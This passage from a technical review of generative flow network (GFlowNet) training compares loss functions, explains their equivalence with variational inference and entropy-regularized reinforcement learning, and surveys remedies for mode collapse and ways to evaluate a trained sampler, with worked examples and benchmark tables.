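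A second test separated the effect of trajectory length from the difficulty of the target. The objects were strings of 120 bits, and the reward fell with the distance to the nearest of 60 hidden strings. The network added *k* bits at a time, so the same problem could take 120 steps with two options each (*k* = 1) or 12 steps with 1,024 options each (*k* = 10). Trajectory balance gave the best rank correlation between sampling probability and reward at every *k*. Flow matching improved as the trajectories became shorter, which is what slow backward learning would predict, but having many options per step also hurt it. (Strings built from left to right have one predecessor each, so flow matching and detailed balance are the same loss here.)

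When the task was to build molecules from fragments in at most eight steps, trajectory balance also matched probabilities to rewards best on molecules held back from training. This held across 16 combinations of settings, with three runs each. Training was up to five times faster than with flow matching, mainly because the network no longer had to process each state's predecessors. The speedup seemed smaller on newer hardware.

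Madan and colleagues then made the hypergrid harder by lowering R₀ to 0.0001. Trajectory balance missed some modes on every grid larger than 8 × 8, while subtrajectory balance still did well. They also compared the losses on two protein design tasks, where a separate network predicts the reward. The scores are the mean rewards of the best 100 sequences out of 2,048:

| Task | Flow matching / detailed balance | Trajectory balance | Subtrajectory balance |
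|---|---|---|---|
| Antimicrobial peptides, up to 60 amino acids | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Fluorescent proteins, 237 amino acids | 0.30 | 0.76 | 1.18 |

The peptide result is less impressive than it looks. Subtrajectory balance beat trajectory balance by 0.06, but trajectory balance itself scored 0.05 higher than the 0.85 Whitammer and colleagues had reported for it on the same task, with no change to the loss. The scores of all the other methods are identical in the two papers. The gap for the longer proteins is much larger, and it supports the idea that shorter pieces help most with long trajectories. But the mean reward of the best 100 only measures how well a sampler finds good sequences, not whether it produces them in the right proportions.

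### Equivalence with variational inference

Suppose we train with trajectory balance using only the network's own samples and a fixed backward policy. Write δ(τ) for the logarithm inside the squared loss. Averaged over samples, the gradient for the forward policy is

$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim P_F}\big[\nabla\,\delta(\tau)^2\big]=2\,\mathbb E_{\tau\sim P_F}\big[\delta(\tau)\,\nabla\log P_F(\tau)\big]=2\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(P_F(\tau)\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{R(x)P_B(\tau\mid x)}{Z}\right)$$

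The last step works because the average of ∇log P_F(τ) is zero, so any constant in δ drops out, including an error in log Z. The right-hand side contains the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence between the network's trajectories and the target trajectories, which is the standard objective of variational inference. Whitammer and colleagues derive this in an appendix, and *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) develops it further. The learned log Z is a *baseline*, a number subtracted to reduce the noise without changing the average update. For the coin-flipping network, the evidence lower bound is 1.762, the average of the bracketed term in the batch formula. It is below log 6 = 1.792 by the divergence, 0.029.

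A model trained with trajectory balance on its own samples tends to leave out modes, as it would under the reverse divergence. The squared loss was not entirely new. Whitammer and colleagues acknowledge that it generalizes a loss Mnih and Gregor used in 2014 to reduce noise in variational inference.

The two methods differ when the trajectories come from a source other than the current network, such as a store of earlier samples. Trajectory balance can use these trajectories without reweighting, because the correct sampler has zero loss on any trajectory. The reverse divergence is an average over the network's own samples, so other trajectories would need reweighting.

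A comparison on the Ising model, the physics benchmark with log Z near 310, suggests how much this can matter. The model is a 16 × 16 lattice of spins that each point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbours. At the benchmark's lower temperature, nearly all spins in a configuration point the same way, and that direction is equally likely to be up or down. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues reprint results for a diffusion sampler, a related network that turns noise into a configuration step by step. When it learned with trajectory balance from its own samples, its magnetization error was 0.97, so almost every sample pointed in the same direction. Adding a store of earlier samples reduced the error to 0.04.

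### Equivalence with reinforcement learning

Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, also called entropy-regularized or soft reinforcement learning, had seemed unsuitable for anything but trees. Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, prove that a change of reward removes this restriction. Besides log R(x) at the end, the sampler receives log P_B(s|s′) for every construction step, and the entropy of its choices counts with a weight of exactly 1. The average total for a policy is then

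$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim P_F}\Big[\log R(x)+\sum_t\log P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t)-\sum_t\log P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1})\Big]=\log Z-\mathrm{KL}$$

where KL is the same reverse divergence as before. The policy with the highest total is the one that samples correctly. In the three-set example, each of the two trajectories to {1,2} now receives log 3 + log ½ = log 1.5 instead of log 3, so together they count for 3 instead of 6. Deleu's correction for multiple paths leads to the same equivalence.

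The losses for generative flow networks also correspond to losses in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning terms, the logarithm of a state's flow is the state's *value* under the best policy. Tiapkin and colleagues show that detailed balance and trajectory balance are versions of existing soft reinforcement learning algorithms. Madan and colleagues note that, if each state has only one predecessor, the loss on a single piece of a trajectory is the same as the loss in *path consistency learning*, a method from 2017.

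Given these results, GFlowNets' new contributions are mainly the backward policy and a set of losses that work with trajectories from any source. The equivalences also cast doubt on some early comparisons. In 2021, Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues tried *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and found that it collapsed onto a few modes. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues point out that this version had neither the step rewards nor the required entropy term. The collapse was therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning cannot train a good sampler, because the best possible policy under that setup was to produce the highest-reward object every time, which is {1,2} in the three-set example.

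### Proximal policy optimization with the corrected reward

Zykova-Myzina and colleagues tried again with both components. Their algorithm, Ent-PPO, does not need to learn Z. It samples a batch of trajectories from the current policy, uses a second network to predict the total still to come from each state, and raises the probability of steps that led to more than predicted. It reuses each batch for several rounds of updates. Clipping removes the incentive to change a step's probability too far, and a divergence term corrects the entropy as the policy moves away from the one that produced the batch.

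On a hypergrid with 160,000 cells and two small sequence problems, the method matched or beat all the standard losses with just one round per batch, and more rounds improved it further. VarGrad performed comparably on the sequence problems but failed on the hypergrid. The largest gap was on the largest problem, building molecules atom by atom in up to about 128 steps, where trajectory balance seemed to miss parts of the target. With 16 or more rounds per batch, performance suffered without the divergence term, and training failed altogether without clipping.

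The lead was much smaller on the Ising model. The table shows results at the lower temperature, with a lower bound on log Z computed from the sampler's output and an upper bound estimated from approximate samples of the target. For a perfect sampler, the two bounds would be equal and the magnetization error would be zero.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound | Magnetization error |
|---|---|---|---|
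| Detailed balance | 309.53 | 525.82 | 0.980 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 309.53 | 537.09 | 0.980 |
| VarGrad | 310.44 | 310.59 | 0.019 |
| Trajectory balance | 310.47 | 310.51 | 0.006 |
| Ent-PPO, two rounds | 310.47 | 310.50 | 0.013 |

Trajectory balance and Ent-PPO performed almost equally here. Ent-PPO was somewhat better at the higher temperature, where the gap between its bounds was 0.35, compared with 0.55 for trajectory balance. Subtrajectory balance, which performed best in 2023, collapsed onto one direction of the spins at both temperatures, even though each trajectory had only 32 steps. Its success on one kind of problem evidently doesn't carry over to all others.

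Most of these comparisons use three runs per method, and the rankings can depend on details of the benchmark. Niu and colleagues' earlier policy-gradient method, based on *trust-region policy optimization*, did worse in the new experiments than in its original paper. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues traced most of the difference to the hypergrid's background reward, which the earlier paper had set to 0.01 instead of 0.001. The higher value makes the modes easier to find and reduces the differences between the methods.

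### Information-geometric updates

Raykov and Veiga (2026), in *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets*, keep trajectory balance and change the way the network follows its gradient. Ordinary gradient descent limits how far the parameters move. But a small change in the parameters can alter the sampler a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. The *natural gradient* instead limits how far the distribution over trajectories moves, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If *h* is the ordinary gradient, the update is

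$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(\mathcal I+\epsilon I)^{-1}h,\qquad \mathcal I=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim P_F}\big[\nabla\log P_F(\tau)\,\nabla\log P_F(\tau)^{\top}\big]$$

where η is the step size, *I* is the identity matrix and ε is a small number that keeps the inversion stable. The matrix 𝓘 is the *Fisher information*. It has as many rows and columns as the network has parameters, so larger networks need approximations.

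The gains are clearest on small synthetic targets. On one with eight clusters, the total variation distance (half the summed absolute difference between the sampled and target probabilities) fell from 0.190 to about 0.170. On another with 36 modes, the sampler found 24 or 25 instead of 16. The test closest to scientific use was learning causal graphs from real protein-signalling measurements, where the relative loss averaged 0.734 over 500 updates, against 0.751 for Adam, the usual optimizer. But Adam also reached 0.734 with a simple limit on how far the policy could move per update, and no method recovered more accurate graphs than the others. Much of the benefit on real data may therefore come from keeping each update small, which doesn't require a Fisher matrix.

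### Which loss to use

Trajectory balance is a sensible starting point for most problems. It has few parts, can be trained on trajectories from any source, and came close to the best of the newer methods on the Ising model. A high learning rate for log Z is advisable, and learning the backward policy is also worthwhile if objects can be built in many orders.

Subtrajectory balance is worth trying alongside trajectory balance when trajectories have a hundred steps or more, or when rewards are negligible almost everywhere. The Ising results are a strong reason to compare the two before adopting subtrajectory balance. Flow matching has few advantages when states have many predecessors. Detailed balance makes more sense when every partial object is also a valid object with its own reward, as with causal graphs. The network then receives a reward at every step, which removes much of the delay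 that makes local losses slow.

Estimating log Z from the batch suits a network that serves many data sets, because each has its own Z and a single learned number cannot fit them all. Each batch then needs several trajectories for the same data set. Ent-PPO is a strong candidate for large problems where rewards are quick to compute, since it needs fresh samples throughout training. If each reward requires a laboratory experiment or a long simulation, a loss that can reuse old trajectories is safer.

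## Finding all the good hypotheses during training

Trajectory balance can learn from any trajectory, but it doesn't provide a way to find good ones. Trajectories are usually sampled from the network itself, so training on them can't reveal a good hypothesis that the network never produces. *Mode collapse* occurs when a sampler covers some modes of the target distribution and misses others.

### A missed mode leaves no trace

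Suppose there are two good hypotheses, each with a reward of 3 and a single trajectory leading to it. All other hypotheses have negligible reward, so the total reward Z is 6. Now suppose a network always generates the first hypothesis and estimates Z as 3. Its trajectory balance loss is (log(3 × 1/3))² = 0 on everything it generates, so it looks fully trained, yet it leaves out half of the posterior.

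Now suppose the network produces the second hypothesis once in a million samples. The loss on its trajectory is then (log(3 × 10⁻⁶/3))², or about 191. This is large, but it adds only 0.0002 to the average loss over the network's own samples. The second hypothesis has about a 6% chance of appearing in a thousand batches of 64 trajectories.

Training on trajectories from a source other than the network changes this. If half of the trajectories in each batch lead to the second hypothesis, the loss can reach zero on both hypotheses only when each has probability 1/2 and the estimate of Z is 6. The network's own samples then include both hypotheses.

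The two Kullback-Leibler divergences behave very differently for the collapsed network. The second row of the table shows how fast each divergence falls as the network raises the log-odds of the second hypothesis.

| | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.69 | 6.21 |
| Pull towards the second hypothesis | 0.000014 | 0.5 |

On-policy trajectory balance follows the reverse divergence, which barely pushes the sampler toward the missing hypothesis. The value of this divergence is 0.69, the difference between log 6 and log 3, so computing it requires knowing that Z is 6. The forward divergence would correct the error quickly, but estimating it requires samples from the target, half of which would be the missing hypothesis. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) extends the link between GFlowNet losses and variational inference to a family of divergences. This gives more penalties to choose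 from, but none can act on a mode that is absent from the training data.

### Do GFlowNets avoid mode collapse?

The common claim that GFlowNets avoid mode collapse "by construction", repeated in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is true of the optimum, where the loss is zero on every trajectory. But training may end far from the optimum. Younis, Viviano and colleagues point out in *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) that the balance conditions can be badly violated on undiscovered modes while the measured loss looks converged.

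In practice, GFlowNets miss modes. da Silva, Souza and Lahlou (2026), in *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets*, write that GFlowNets often fail on simple targets with several modes, even when the number of objects is fairly small. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) reports that language models trained as GFlowNets can collapse, producing outputs with nearly identical openings.

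Samplers can also fail in the opposite way, by producing too many low-reward objects. Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023) found this in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, using biological problems small enough to list every object. The average reward of the samples rose very slowly towards the correct value, and sometimes did not reach it in tens of thousands of training rounds. They also cite an earlier molecule experiment in which the logarithm of the sampling probability rose by only 0.58 for each unit of log reward, so a molecule with ten times the reward was about four times as likely to appear, instead of ten. Counting the modes such a sampler finds would not reveal that its samples are too spread out.

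*The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) studies a learner that doesn't know the reward function and sees only noisy rewards for the objects it tries. The learner's loss is the reverse divergence between its samples and the target, summed over T rounds. In standard models with a fixed temperature, this loss grows only like log T, while the corresponding loss in a search for the single best object grows like √T. The paper also gives matching bounds for the forward divergence, so the learner doesn't neglect modes.

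However, the regret bounds assume that the learner can sample exactly from the distribution implied by its current reward estimate. A GFlowNet can look up the reward of any object but has to learn how to sample, so the bounds don't apply to a collapsed network. They do suggest that an unknown reward is a smaller obstacle than an imperfect sampler, at least where the rewards of some objects are informative about the others.

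### Random steps and tempering

The simplest remedy is to choose a random step some of the time during training, say 5%. This needs no second network and no memory, and it gives every trajectory some chance of appearing, which formally satisfies the theory.

Taking random steps works when a mode is one or two unusual steps away. But suppose that reaching it takes ten particular steps, each chosen from four options, and that the policy has almost stopped choosing any of them. If 5% of steps are random, they produce the whole sequence with probability (0.05/4)¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁹. Larger batches don't help, because the expected number of trajectories needed is still about 10¹⁹. Taking random steps more often makes the mode easier to reach, but the policy then trains mostly on poor objects.

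*Tempering* raises the reward to a power below 1 for the policy that collects trajectories. A power of 0.25 reduces a peak from 3,000 times the background reward to about 7 times, so the collecting policy is less likely to concentrate on it. The main sampler must still train on the original reward. Tempering also doesn't direct the sampler towards modes it hasn't reached.

Chen, Drapeau and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives*, change the loss itself. They argue that the standard losses always mix the forward and backward policies equally, and they make this mix adjustable. On benchmarks with sets, bit sequences and molecules, they report finding up to ten times as many modes, but their method adds a parameter to tune.

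### Replay buffers and local search

A *replay buffer* stores finished objects with their rewards. To train on a stored object again, the program takes it apart with the backward policy and uses the resulting trajectory, without recalculating the reward. Shen and colleagues fill a fixed share of each replay batch with the highest-reward objects found so far and draw the rest from the other stored objects. Other versions favour objects on which the network has a high loss.

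A buffer keeps the model from forgetting a mode, but it can't contain an object that nobody has found. When scientists already know some rival theories, they can add them to the buffer by hand. In the two-hypothesis example, a single entry would be enough to expose the error.

*Local search* starts from a good object and looks for others near it:

1. The backward policy removes the last few steps.
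2. The forward policy rebuilds the object, usually in a different way.
3. The program keeps the new object if its reward is higher, or with a probability that depends on the rewards, as in MCMC.

Each attempt requires calculating the reward, which takes a lot of compute if the reward comes from a simulation. The method also has difficulty moving between distant modes separated by bad hypotheses, as an MCMC chain with small steps does.

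### An adaptive teacher

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers*, train a second GFlowNet, the *teacher*, to produce objects on which the main one, the *student*, has a high loss. Unlike a buffer, the teacher can produce objects that neither network has seen, if it picks up a pattern in where the student goes wrong. Its reward is

$$\log R_{\text{teacher}}(x)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim P_B(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\big(\epsilon+w(\tau)\,\delta(\tau)^2\big)\big]+\alpha\log R(x)$$

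Here δ(τ)² is the student's trajectory balance loss, and ε is a small constant. The weight *w* is 20 if the student produces the trajectory too rarely and 1 if it produces it too often, because missing a mode is worse than wasting samples. The last term steers the teacher away from the student's errors on low-reward objects. In the two-hypothesis example, the loss term is about 20 × 191 for the missing hypothesis and close to ε for the other.

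In each round, the program draws a batch from the student, the teacher or a replay buffer, computes the rewards once, and updates both networks. As the student learns a region, the teacher's reward there falls, and the teacher shifts its sampling elsewhere. The method requires training a second network, whose target keeps changing during training.

The main test was a harder version of the hypergrid, the grid benchmark from the comparison of losses. Cells with almost no reward separate a region of modest reward in the middle from the highest-reward cells, each of which counts as a mode. All methods used trajectory balance, and the figures are averages over five runs. Distances to the target are in units of 10⁻⁵ for the first grid and 10⁻⁶ for the second.

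| Source of training trajectories | Modes, 256 × 256 grid | Distance | Modes, 32 × 32 × 32 × 32 grid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own samples | 734 | 1.74 | 17 | 1.635 |
| With random steps | 673 | 1.75 | 24 | 1.634 |
| With a bonus for novelty | 1,045 | 1.55 | 25 | 1.664 |
| With replay of high rewards | 2,165 | 1.55 | 120 | 1.648 |
| With replay of high losses | 2,055 | 1.71 | 47 | 1.639 |
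| With a teacher | 2,453 | 0.94 | 247 | 1.634 |

With the teacher, the network found almost all of the modes on the two-dimensional grid and nearly halved its distance to the target. On the four-dimensional grid, it found far more modes than any other method but still missed four out of five of the 1,296 given by the reward formula. Its distance to the target there was practically the same as that of a network that found 17 modes. A smaller grid shows even more clearly that a network can find modes without sampling them correctly. A network trained with replay of high rewards found all 676 modes there, but ended about twice as far from the target as one trained on its own samples.

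Kim and colleagues also tried two synthetic continuous targets. On one with 25 separate peaks and a true log Z of 0, training on the network's own samples gave a lower bound of −1.1 and an upper bound of 18.3. With a teacher, the bounds were −0.14 and 0.12. (Sequential Monte Carlo, which needs no trained network, came equally close to this target but did worse on the second, a 32-dimensional one.)

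Training with the teacher also found more modes than training on the network's own samples in four non-synthetic tasks with small molecules, DNA and RNA. The rewards came from trained predictors, so the extra modes are objects with high predicted scores, and nobody tested them in a laboratory.

### Divergent trajectory balance

Other methods also train a separate network to explore, but give it a different reward. *Sibling-augmented GFlowNets* add a bonus for unfamiliar states. The bonus is the error one network makes when predicting the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. This error is large for states the first network has rarely been trained on.

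Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Avoid What You Know*, object that such bonuses, like the student's loss, are errors of neural networks and have no common scale with the reward. An explorer that adds them to the reward may keep returning to good regions that the main sampler already knows. Their alternative, *divergent trajectory balance*, excludes those regions outright. It calls an object over-allocated if the main sampler's estimate of Z times the probability it gives the object is at least α times the object's reward. The explorer's loss is

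$$\mathcal L_\nabla(\tau)=\left(\log\left[\frac{Z_\nabla\,P_F^\nabla(\tau)}{R(x)^\beta\,P_B^\nabla(\tau\mid x)}+\mathbf 1\{x\text{ is over-allocated}\}\right]\right)^2$$

where the symbol ∇ marks the explorer's own policies and its own estimate of Z. For most objects the second term is zero, which leaves ordinary trajectory balance with a tempered reward. For an over-allocated object the second term is 1, and the loss can vanish only if the explorer never produces the object.

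Suppose α = 0.2 and β = 1 in the two-hypothesis example. The main sampler gives the first hypothesis an estimated flow of 3 × 1 = 3, which is above the threshold of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the explorer should avoid it. The second hypothesis has a flow of 0.000003 and is the explorer's only target, with Z_∇ = 3. The main sampler then trains on both networks' trajectories, weighting its own by Z/(Z + Z_∇), which is one half here. Once the flow to the second hypothesis passes 0.6, the explorer's target excludes it, and ordinary training has to raise the flow the rest of the way. If α is at most 1, the explorer's weight falls to zero when the main sampler is exact.

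This assumes that the explorer finds the second hypothesis. The explorer learns from its own samples and occasional random steps, so it can also miss a mode. Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that if both networks have collapsed onto the same region, the average update pushes the explorer out of it. This is an advantage over random steps, but the update pushes the explorer towards everything outside that region, and in a large space almost all of that is worthless. The method also requires a second network and two more settings, and its judgement about over-allocation is based on a single random trajectory.

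The tests compared divergent trajectory balance with random steps, adaptive teachers and sibling-augmented networks. For fairness, the methods that draw from two networks in every round used half the batch size. Divergent trajectory balance came closest to the target on a two-dimensional grid with 16 cells per side and on a random-walk problem with two rings of high reward. On the random-walk problem, random steps left the sampler concentrated on one ring. These grids are far smaller than the ones on which the adaptive teacher still missed most modes, so it is unclear which method would do better on the larger ones.

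The test closest to an application was designing antimicrobial peptides of up to ten amino acids, a space of about 10¹³ sequences. Over 15 runs, the method found about ten times as many distinct sequences predicted to have at least a 95% chance of being active. The predictions came from a classifier trained to distinguish known antimicrobial peptides from random sequences, which is much easier than predicting which new peptides work. Sequences that differed by one amino acid also counted as separate discoveries. The result shows faster search, but the evidence that the method samples in the right proportions comes only from synthetic targets.

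A second network may not be necessary. Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026), in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, observe that the average loss over a network's own samples can fall either because the errors shrink or because the network stops visiting places where they are large. Standard training leaves out the second effect because it treats the sampling distribution as fixed during each update. Dall'Antonia et al. set up a game between a sampler and an adversary, merge the two into one network, and report faster convergence and better exploration on standard benchmarks.

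### Mixtures of GFlowNets

If one network always misses something, several networks might miss different things. Independent copies often find the same easy modes, however. Younis and colleagues therefore train K samplers together with a classifier that divides the objects among them. The classifier gives sampler *k* a share *f_k(x)* of each object, with shares that add up to 1, and the sampler trains on the reward *R(x)f_k(x)*. To draw from the mixture, one picks sampler *k* with probability *Z_k/Z*, where *Z_k* is its own partition function, and takes a sample from it:

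$$\sum_{k}\frac{Z_k}{Z}\cdot\frac{R(x)f_k(x)}{Z_k}=\frac{R(x)}{Z}\sum_k f_k(x)=\frac{R(x)}{Z}$$

In the two-hypothesis example, two samplers can each specialize in one hypothesis. An estimate of 3 is then correct for both, and the mixture chooses between the samplers at random. Because the classifier learns to predict which sampler produced an object, each sampler's reward shifts towards what it already produces, and small differences between the samplers grow. But if both have found only the first hypothesis, they may divide it between them. Their estimates then add up to 3, and the mixture has the same invisible error as a single network.

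In an extended version, the samplers also exchange trajectories. Each can send up to 128 of its 1,024 trajectories per step to the samplers the classifier attributes them to.

Younis and colleagues ran up to 64 samplers on ten-dimensional hypergrids with six different rewards. Each method had a total budget of 262 million trajectories, so each sampler trained less in larger groups. The baselines were independent samplers, one policy trained in parallel on many machines, and an evolutionary method that mutates a population of networks and passes its best trajectories to a single learner. On the two rewards where the exchange helped most, independent samplers and parallel training lost up to 90% of their modes as the group grew, while the mixture with exchange kept its coverage. When the modes were tiny and far apart, no method gained from larger groups, and only the evolutionary method found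 them all, with up to eight networks.

A second test used a genetic map of wheat. Each genotype has 20 positions that are either on or off, and the 1,024 best designs have exactly one position on in each of ten pairs. With 64 samplers, the mixture with exchange found 39% of these designs, while independent samplers found 31% and parallel training found 20%. Without exchange, the mixture did no better than independent samplers. These percentages are low for a problem with only 2²⁰, or about a million, possible genotypes, since a program could have scored all of them with 0.4% of the budget. The map is real, but because a formula defines the reward, this method's gains are also limited to synthetic targets so far. The exchange also takes time. With 64 samplers, one training step took 1.48 seconds, compared with 1.25 for parallel training and 0.71 for independent samplers.

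da Silva and colleagues avoid most of this cost by fixing the division in advance. A single network receives the number of a part as an additional input, and the program blocks any step from which that part is out of reach. On a line of 256 positions with a peak near each end, an ordinary GFlowNet needed more than three times as many training steps to fit the target as well. The method also learned faster on sets, grids and a type of causal graph, with little change in the time per step.

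The parts are hard to choose. For an arbitrary division, deciding whether a half-built object can still end up in its assigned part is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Counting elements is easy, so da Silva and colleagues mostly divide objects by size. But in the two-protein problem, the rival theories A → B and B → A both have one arrow, so dividing by the number of arrows would put them in the same part. Dividing by whether the graph contains A → B would separate them and is just as easy to check, but choosing that division requires someone to already suspect where the theories differ.

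## Checking a trained sampler

Even if a network explored thoroughly during training, we still need to check whether it samples in the right proportions. The training loss is the most readily available measure, and some theory supports using it. *Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets* proves that the KL divergence between the sampler and the target is at most the trajectory balance objective that training minimizes. This bound helps only if the loss is averaged over trajectories that include those the sampler rarely generates. In the two-hypothesis example, the loss averaged over the network's own samples was only 0.0002, even though the network missed half of the posterior.

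The loss is also a poor measure of how much each error matters. Suppose a network sends twice the correct flow into one of the states it can reach from the start, and everything else is right. If that state should receive half of the total probability, it now receives two thirds. If it should receive a thousandth, it now receives about two thousandths. Both errors add the same amount, (log 2)² or about 0.48, to the detailed balance loss for that step. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that the damage from an unbalanced step depends on the flow passing through it. A proper check therefore has to examine the finished objects.

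### Targets small enough to enumerate

If a computer can list every object, it can compare the sampler's probabilities *P(x)* with the target probabilities directly. The usual measure is the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac12\sum_x\left|P(x)-\frac{R(x)}{Z}\right|$$

In the three-set example, the network that decided every choice by a fair coin produces {1}, {2} and {1,2} with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, while the target probabilities are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The total variation distance between the two distributions is ½ × (1/12 + 1/12 + 0), or about 0.083. The network's probability for any event, such as "the set contains 1", differs from the target's by at most this amount.

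For a small state graph, a program can compute P(x) exactly by passing probabilities forward from state to state. Estimating P(x) by counting samples adds noise. The software library *gfnx* (Tiapkin, Agarkov and colleagues, 2025) counts the last 200,000 objects sampled on a grid with 160,000 cells. If all those cells had equal rewards, even a perfect sampler would score about 0.36, because many cells would get no samples and others would get two or three. The library therefore reports a perfect sampler's score next to the trained sampler's.

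Causal graphs on five variables are also few enough to list. For these, Tiapkin and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that stays finite when the sampler leaves out a graph. They also report correlations for the probabilities of single arrows and of paths between variables, which biologists often want to know.

Shen and colleagues compared only the rewards of the samples with the rewards the target would give. This comparison doesn't require the probability of any object, but it cannot distinguish objects with equal rewards. In the protein example, a sampler that produced A → B in 91% of cases and never B → A would pass this check.

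Testing the sampler on a small version of the problem is worthwhile even when the real one is enormous. The test takes little compute and exposes mistakes in the setup, such as counting paths instead of objects or forgetting the correction for symmetric graphs.

### Correlation of probability with reward

With more than about 10¹⁰ objects, a direct comparison is out of reach, according to Henrique and Mesquita, in *Streaming, Distributed, and Asynchronous Amortized Inference*. We can still estimate how likely the sampler is to produce one particular object, by taking the object apart several times with the backward policy:

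$$P(x)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim P_B(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{P_F(\tau)}{P_B(\tau\mid x)}\right]$$

For the coin-flipping network and {1,2}, each of the two trajectories has a forward probability of 1/4 and a backward probability of 1/2. The ratio is 1/2 for both, which is the correct probability of sampling {1,2}. In larger problems the ratios vary, and Tiapkin and colleagues average ten of them. Any valid backward policy works, but the one used in training gives a less noisy estimate.

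If the sampler is correct, log P(x) equals log R(x) minus the constant log Z, so a plot of log P(x) against log R(x) for a set of test objects should be a line with slope 1. Most papers report only the correlation, which ignores the slope. Suppose a sampler gives the three sets probabilities proportional to R(x) raised to the power 0.58, the slope that an early molecule experiment found. The probabilities are then 0.23, 0.34 and 0.43 instead of 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50, but the correlation is still 1. Shen and colleagues criticize the rank correlation in earlier papers for the same reason. Reporting the fitted slope as well takes no further computation.

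The choice of test objects matters at least as much. For the benchmark with 120-bit strings, Tiapkin and colleagues start from the 60 hidden strings that define the reward and flip between 0 and 119 random bits, which gives 7,200 test strings spread around all the modes. This would expose a mode the sampler had missed. For evolutionary trees, where nobody knows the modes in advance, they test on 32 trees drawn from the sampler itself. A high correlation there shows that the sampler ranks its own trees correctly, but it isn't evidence about trees the sampler never builds.

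### Lower and upper bounds on log Z

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is the average of log(R·P_B/P_F) over the sampler's own trajectories. The evidence upper bound (EUBO) is the average of the same quantity over trajectories that start from fair samples of the target and run backwards. The ELBO is below log Z by the reverse KL divergence, and the EUBO is above log Z by the forward KL divergence.

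For the coin-flipping network, the lower bound was 1.762. Averaging the logs of its four ratios (4, 8, 6 and 6) using the target's probabilities (1/6, 2/6, 1/4 and 1/4) gives an upper bound of 1.820. The true value, 1.792, lies between them. *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* (2025) recommends using the gap between the bounds to measure quality. *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) warns against relying on the lower bound alone, because a sampler that has collapsed onto a few modes can still score well on it.

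*Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) lists fair samples from the target as a requirement for the upper bound, but these are difficult to get. Sometimes a special algorithm provides them. For the Ising model, *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* (2026) uses the Swendsen-Wang algorithm, an MCMC method that flips whole clusters of spins at once. The chain runs for 65,536 steps to remove the influence of its starting point, then for another 16.8 million, from which every 1,024th configuration becomes a test sample.

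Another solution is to design a target that is easy to sample by other means. *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* (Gritsaev, Katasonov and colleagues, 2026) uses strings of random symbols followed by checksums, which can be calculated from the earlier symbols apart from a little noise. Anyone who knows the formula can sample from the target directly, and log Z is exactly 0. The GFlowNet is trained using only the reward. When it had to fill in the random symbols before the checksums, all ten runs converged, after 8,575 iterations on average. With a uniform backward policy, which allows every order, none of the ten runs converged within 100,000 iterations. A uniform backward policy can therefore be a poor default if one construction order is much easier to learn than the rest.

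An upper bound from unfair samples is worse than no bound. Suppose the reference chain in the two-hypothesis example got stuck on the same hypothesis as the network. Both averages would be log 3 = 1.10, so the gap would be zero even though log Z is 1.79.

### Effective sample size

Dividing an object's reward by its sampling probability gives a weight, *w* = R(x)/P(x). If the sampler is correct, all the weights equal Z. The *effective sample size*, here as a share of the number of samples *n*, measures how even they are:

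$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The coin-flipping network gives {1}, {2} and {1,2} weights of 4, 8 and 6. In a large sample, its effective sample size would be 36/38, or about 95%, of the number of samples drawn, so 1,000 weighted samples are about as useful as 950 fair ones. When an object has many construction orders, the ratio R·P_B/P_F of the sampled trajectory can replace *w*, though this makes the weights somewhat more uneven.

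Over a large sample, the plain average of the weights approaches the total reward of all the objects the sampler can produce. If that average falls short of an independent estimate of Z, the sampler can't produce some of the objects that have reward.

### The flow-consistency test

da Silva and colleagues proposed a test that needs neither Z nor samples from the target. They call it *flow consistency in subgraphs* (FCS). One picks a small set *S* of finished objects, rescales both the sampling probabilities and the rewards so that each adds up to 1 within *S*, and takes the total variation distance between the two. The score is the average over many such sets:

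$$\mathrm{FCS}=\mathbb E_S\left[\frac12\sum_{x\in S}\left|\frac{P(x)}{\sum_{y\in S}P(y)}-\frac{R(x)}{\sum_{y\in S}R(y)}\right|\right]$$

For example, the coin-flipping network produces {1} and {2} equally often, so within this pair each has probability 1/2. In proportion to their rewards, the probabilities should be 1/3 and 2/3, so the distance is 1/6. The distances for the other two pairs are 1/12 and 1/15, and the average of the three is 0.106. If *S* contained all three sets, the score would be the ordinary total variation distance, 0.083.

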